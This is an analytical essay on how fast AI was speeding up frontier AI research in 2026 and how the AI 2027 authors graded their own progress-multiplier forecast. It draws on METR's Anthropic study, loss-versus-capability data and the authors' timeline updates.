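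A backlog can produce a very steep curve even if researchers never work any faster. Suppose that they make one unit of progress a year, but that none of it reaches a finished model for two years. If everything then arrives within six months, along with the work done in those months, the record will show no progress for two years, followed by 2.5 units in half a year.

The dates favour gw's explanation for the start of the drop. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so the methods behind a model from March 2026 mostly date from 2025, when AI's contribution was smaller. Pachocki's outlook also fits, since he thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think it has brought one yet.

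### What the loss misses

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which now produces much of what models can do. The table compares some models' loss with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The figures are Kaplan's, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

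| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points more than GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Ivanov found a similar pattern in reasoning models that anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At a fixed loss, their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall. Measuring loss could therefore miss around half of recent progress, although Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

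Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's recent gains came mainly from bigger training runs, but it doesn't show that AI found the better algorithms. Algorithms' share of progress also affects how total progress converts to the multiplier. If algorithms account for four fifths of progress rather than half, a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up total progress by 40% rather than 25%.

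### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The best estimate of overall pace comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

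The shape of the increase is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it fitted quite well with a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR argues that a jump isn't the whole explanation, but if it is part of the explanation, the growth rate rose by less, and there is less acceleration for AI to explain.

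More computing power is the most obvious other possible cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Compute can still distort measurements of algorithmic progress, because some methods work better in larger training runs. In an example with invented numbers from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a company trains its 2026 model with three times as much compute as its 2025 model, and finds that its old methods would have needed 3.3 times the 2026 compute to match the new model. At the 2025 scale, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. Davidson thinks the distortion is small for companies that measure their progress every few months.

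Human discoveries can also speed up progress for a while. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability clearly sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, well before agents could do much research. Faster hiring could have the same effect.

METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the 1.9 is accurate, AI would be making total progress about 1.7 times as fast. The progress multiplier would then be about 2.4 if algorithms account for half of progress, or 1.9 if they account for four fifths. But outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for this judgement. The 80% is also an estimate for October 2026, and METR thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025, so AI's share in early 2026 was probably lower.

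A high multiplier could also fail to show up in the pace of progress if good ideas were getting harder to find. Even if they weren't, the forecast implies that total progress sped up by only 25% to 40% in early 2026. Estimates for a full year of data range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a change of that size over a few months would be very hard to detect.

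## How have the authors graded the forecast, and is the grade fair?

AI 2027's authors have had to grade this forecast mostly by judgement, because there is so little direct evidence about the multiplier. In February and August 2026 they thought AI was speeding up research much less than the scenario had predicted. In November they concluded that it was now speeding up research more than predicted.

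### The estimate behind the forecast

AI 2027 put the progress multiplier at 1.13 in April 2025, 1.21 in August, 1.30 in December and 1.5 in early 2026.

The forecasters based the 1.13 mostly on their own reasoning and roughly checked it against an informal survey. In late 2024, four researchers at frontier companies had estimated that AI was speeding up their whole company's algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2. A fuller list of answers, running to March 2025, ranged from just over 1.05 to 2. The forecasters went below the median answer of 1.2 partly because they thought researchers forget how much compute limits progress when labour gets faster. At least two respondents seemed not to have separated faster labour from faster overall progress. The forecasters also said they hadn't spent much time on these early numbers.

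Readers soon objected that the estimates were too low or too high. One thought the true multiplier in April 2025 was probably nearer 2, citing a researcher at a leading company and engineers who reported huge gains, but became less confident after hearing about the survey. Another guessed only 1.05 for April 2025 and 1.25 for April 2026, and found 1.5 "somewhat high" but not crazy. This reader wrote that accepting 1.13 as the starting point would have moved their guess most of the way to 1.5.

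The second reader mainly doubted AI 2027's starting point. That reader expected AI's contribution to grow fivefold, from a 5% speedup to 25%, while AI 2027 forecast slightly less than fourfold growth, from 13% to 50%.

The authors later agreed that their base, the estimate for early 2025, was too high. One of them explained to readers that they had published it before the release of METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed developers down (AI Futures Project). The trial is weak evidence for a large correction, since it studied open-source developers rather than frontier researchers. But a base of 1.13 requires a labour uplift of about 1.2 under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, and it's hard to find good evidence that anyone had that much in early 2025.

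### The February 2026 grading

The first grading covered AI 2027's predictions for 2025. It found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. AI's effect on research was well behind schedule.

The pace of progress compares two lengths of time, both counted from April 2025:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a point / time reality took to reach it

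The authors place the full automation of coding 21 months into the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that would take 28 months, until August 2027. If "early 2026" means February, the 50% speedup comes about 10 months in. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in July 2026.

The 65% depends on how the authors combine their measures. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which gave 58% to 66%. Neither average is much evidence about the multiplier, because most of the measures are things like benchmark scores, revenue and company valuations.

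The measures were also inconsistent. METR's time horizon is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The 80% reliability horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' original model. One reader found it odd that uplift was so far behind when time horizons were on schedule, and suspected that the authors were underestimating uplift.

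The gap has a fairly good explanation, though. A model can improve a lot on a coding benchmark without making the research cycle much shorter. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt describes AI completing software projects that would take a person months, provided that the AI could easily test its own work. Most AI research is harder to check. Finding out whether a training method works can require an expensive experiment, and someone has to choose the experiment and interpret it. Greenblatt therefore expected very high performance on easily checked tasks to speed up research moderately, after which companies would quickly hit some other bottleneck.

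### What did "17%" mean?

AI's effect on research scored 17% in the grading. Newman took this to mean that uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted, but he corrected his essay after Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that this was wrong.

However, their replies don't quite match. Kokotajlo said uplift had grown about as fast as expected from a lower starting point, and that the 17% didn't mean progress was only 17% as fast as expected. Lifland said it meant the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which taken literally is 83% of the predicted pace. The three readings imply very different multipliers for December 2025, for which AI 2027 had predicted 1.30.

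| Reading of the 17% | Implied multiplier in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI's contribution was 17% of the predicted 30% speedup | 1.05 |
| Reality moved along the scenario's path at 17% of the predicted pace | 1.16 |
| Reality moved along the path 17% more slowly than predicted | 1.27 |

The middle reading fits best. The authors wrote that their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original figure for early 2025, which was 1.13. A multiplier of 1.27 would have been almost on schedule, so they are unlikely to have called it "behind pace". Lifland probably meant 17% of the predicted pace and worded it badly, but neither reply gives the multiplier used in the calculation.

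Kokotajlo's point about the lower starting point is still right, and it shows why the score was so low. Suppose AI gave no speed-up in April 2025, so the multiplier was 1.00, and it then rose by 0.17 by December, as AI 2027 had predicted. It would have reached 1.17, which the scenario reached in June 2025, two months after it began. Reality would therefore have covered two months of the scenario in eight, a pace of 25%, even though the multiplier rose as fast as predicted.

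The score would also rise over time even if reality stayed equally far behind the scenario. A constant six-month lag would give a pace of 25% after eight months but 75% after two years. When a quantity's starting value was wrong, the lag in months is a much better guide than the pace. Extrapolating the 17% pace would have put the 1.5 multiplier in about 2030, which nobody involved believed.

That makes the score misleading about speed, but the forecast would still be wrong. AI 2027 predicted that the multiplier would reach a particular level, and a company that starts lower and improves at the predicted rate will miss it. The size of the miss depends on what "about as fast" means. If the multiplier started at 1.00 and rose by the same 0.37 that AI 2027 predicted between April 2025 and early 2026, it would reach 1.37, and the forecast would be about three months late. If AI's contribution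 instead started at 5% and grew by the same proportion that AI 2027 predicted, the multiplier would reach only 1.19, and the forecast would be more than half a year late. The authors' later work models the growth of coding uplift as proportional, which favours the second calculation.

In their reply to readers, the authors said the grade was "arguably" too harsh. It was too harsh as a measure of how fast uplift was growing, but it looks fair as a judgement that AI wasn't yet speeding up research as much as the scenario said. Anthropic's staff had reported a median coding uplift of 2 in November 2025, which converts to a multiplier of only about 1.2.

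The February grading also came too early to settle the question. The authors said they used data up to the end of 2025, so they didn't count Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Lifland did, however, describe the uplift figure as a best guess for February.

### The August regrading

Over the spring, the authors came to expect faster AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described things as "close to being on track", since progress at 65% of AI 2027's pace would still bring full coding automation in 2028. Coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the authors expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They based these changes mainly on time horizons and on how impressive the new models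 were. The update gave no new figure for how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that coding uplift had become their favourite basis for forecasting by August. They extrapolated the gain above 1 (no speedup) until it was large enough for full coding automation. The AI Futures Project also regraded AI 2027 and found that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65% in the earlier grading. Some of that rise may come from changes in method, because the authors had dropped several old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025.

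Uplift was still far behind most of the other measures, and the authors again blamed their revised starting point. They admitted that this made the pace a less natural measure for uplift than for the rest. They had also begun to estimate uplift from public and internal models separately instead of using one number for both, which is an improvement because the forecast is about internal use.

Two estimates behind the August update suggest how far uplift lagged the forecast. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, with METR's 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and Greenblatt put private labour uplift at 1.7. Even Greenblatt's figure gives a multiplier of just under 1.4, which AI 2027's path had passed at the start of the year. By August the path would have reached a multiplier of roughly 1.7.

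The two inputs don't fit together very well. Kokotajlo took Greenblatt's labour uplift of 1.7 as a reason to think coding uplift was higher, since AI helps more with coding than with other research work. But if AI helped only with coding, Kwa's simplest model would need a coding uplift of about 2.9 to produce a labour uplift of 1.7. Either AI was already helping substantially with the rest of research, or one of the estimates was off. Both put the multiplier below 1.5, several months after the date of the forecast.

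### The November reversal

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reversed the verdict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluding that AI was now making overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which put its contribution five months ahead of AI 2027. They called this very unexpected. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, everyone on the team thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

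This 1.7 is for AI progress as a whole, whereas Greenblatt's was for how fast people were working. It corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 2.4 if algorithms account for half of progress, and the scenario reaches 2.4 around the start of January 2027. METR studied Anthropic from August to October, so progress would be two to five months ahead of schedule, depending on which month the estimate applies to.

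The new verdict rests on METR's study of Anthropic and its tentative estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the pace were 1.3 times and AI's share were still 80%, the multiplier would be about 1.5, and Anthropic would only just have reached the early-2026 forecast by the autumn. At 3 times, the multiplier would be above 4. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the news was urgent. They said their modelling might contain errors, but probably none that would change the main conclusions.

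Being ahead in October doesn't mean the forecast was right in early 2026. As a rough check, we can work backwards from each estimate to mid-March. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the doubling time for the gain from coding uplift is five months. For the table, we assume that the gain in the progress multiplier grows at the same rate.

| Starting estimate | Multiplier at that date | Implied multiplier in mid-March 2026 |
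|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's coding uplift of 2, August | about 1.2 | about 1.1 |
| Greenblatt's labour uplift of 1.7, taken as of August | about 1.4 | about 1.2 |
| AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in total progress, October | 1.9 to 2.4 | 1.3 to 1.5 |

The range in the last row depends on whether algorithms account for four fifths or half of progress. Only the top of that range matches AI 2027's forecast. The October estimate would also imply a lower figure for March if uplift grew faster than usual between those months, which is quite plausible because the models improved so much over the summer.

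The differences between the rows matter more than any single number. Uplift can't plausibly have grown enough between August and October to explain the gap between the estimates. Most of the change came from new evidence about how much AI had been contributing. The forecasters are grading their forecast against a quantity they have to guess, and a single outside study moved their guess from well behind schedule to well ahead.

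Lifland has openly described uplift as more of an educated guess than the other measures. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, he said it was "really sad" that METR could no longer measure uplift well, because he had hoped to rely on its measurements more. The authors don't seem to have graded themselves generously, since they gave their forecast a very low score in February when they could have defended the original 1.13. But they have no independent measurement to check their grade against, and several of their inputs come from the same few sources: Anthropic's staff, METR and Greenblatt.

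### How far ahead is the leading company?

The authors' grade is clearer for OpenBrain's lead over its competitors, which is three to nine months in the scenario. In February they estimated that the top US company's lead was likely zero to two months, which is entirely below that range.

A reader replied that there was no longer a single leader, because different companies were ahead in different areas, and pointed out that the grading didn't say which company it meant. The complaint is fair, because no one can check whether the real OpenBrain was speeding up more than its rivals without knowing which company it is.

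The same reader had expected OpenBrain to keep Agent-1 to itself for at least four months, but customers now seemed to get the best coding agents about a month after the companies' own staff. One author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. Lifland told Filan that a closer race would probably narrow this gap between internal and public models. Mythos Preview, which came after the graded period, is a partial exception because Anthropic used it internally for six weeks before announcing it.

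A company could have been pulling away from its rivals even if its lead was still short. If one company's algorithmic progress became 50% faster while its rivals got no speed-up, its overall progress would be about 25% faster, and it would gain only one month on them every four months. Starting level, it would need a year to build a three-month lead. The lead at the end of 2025 is therefore weak evidence of which company was progressing faster in early 2026, but it does show that the leading company didn't enter the year with the head start that AI 2027 gave OpenBrain.
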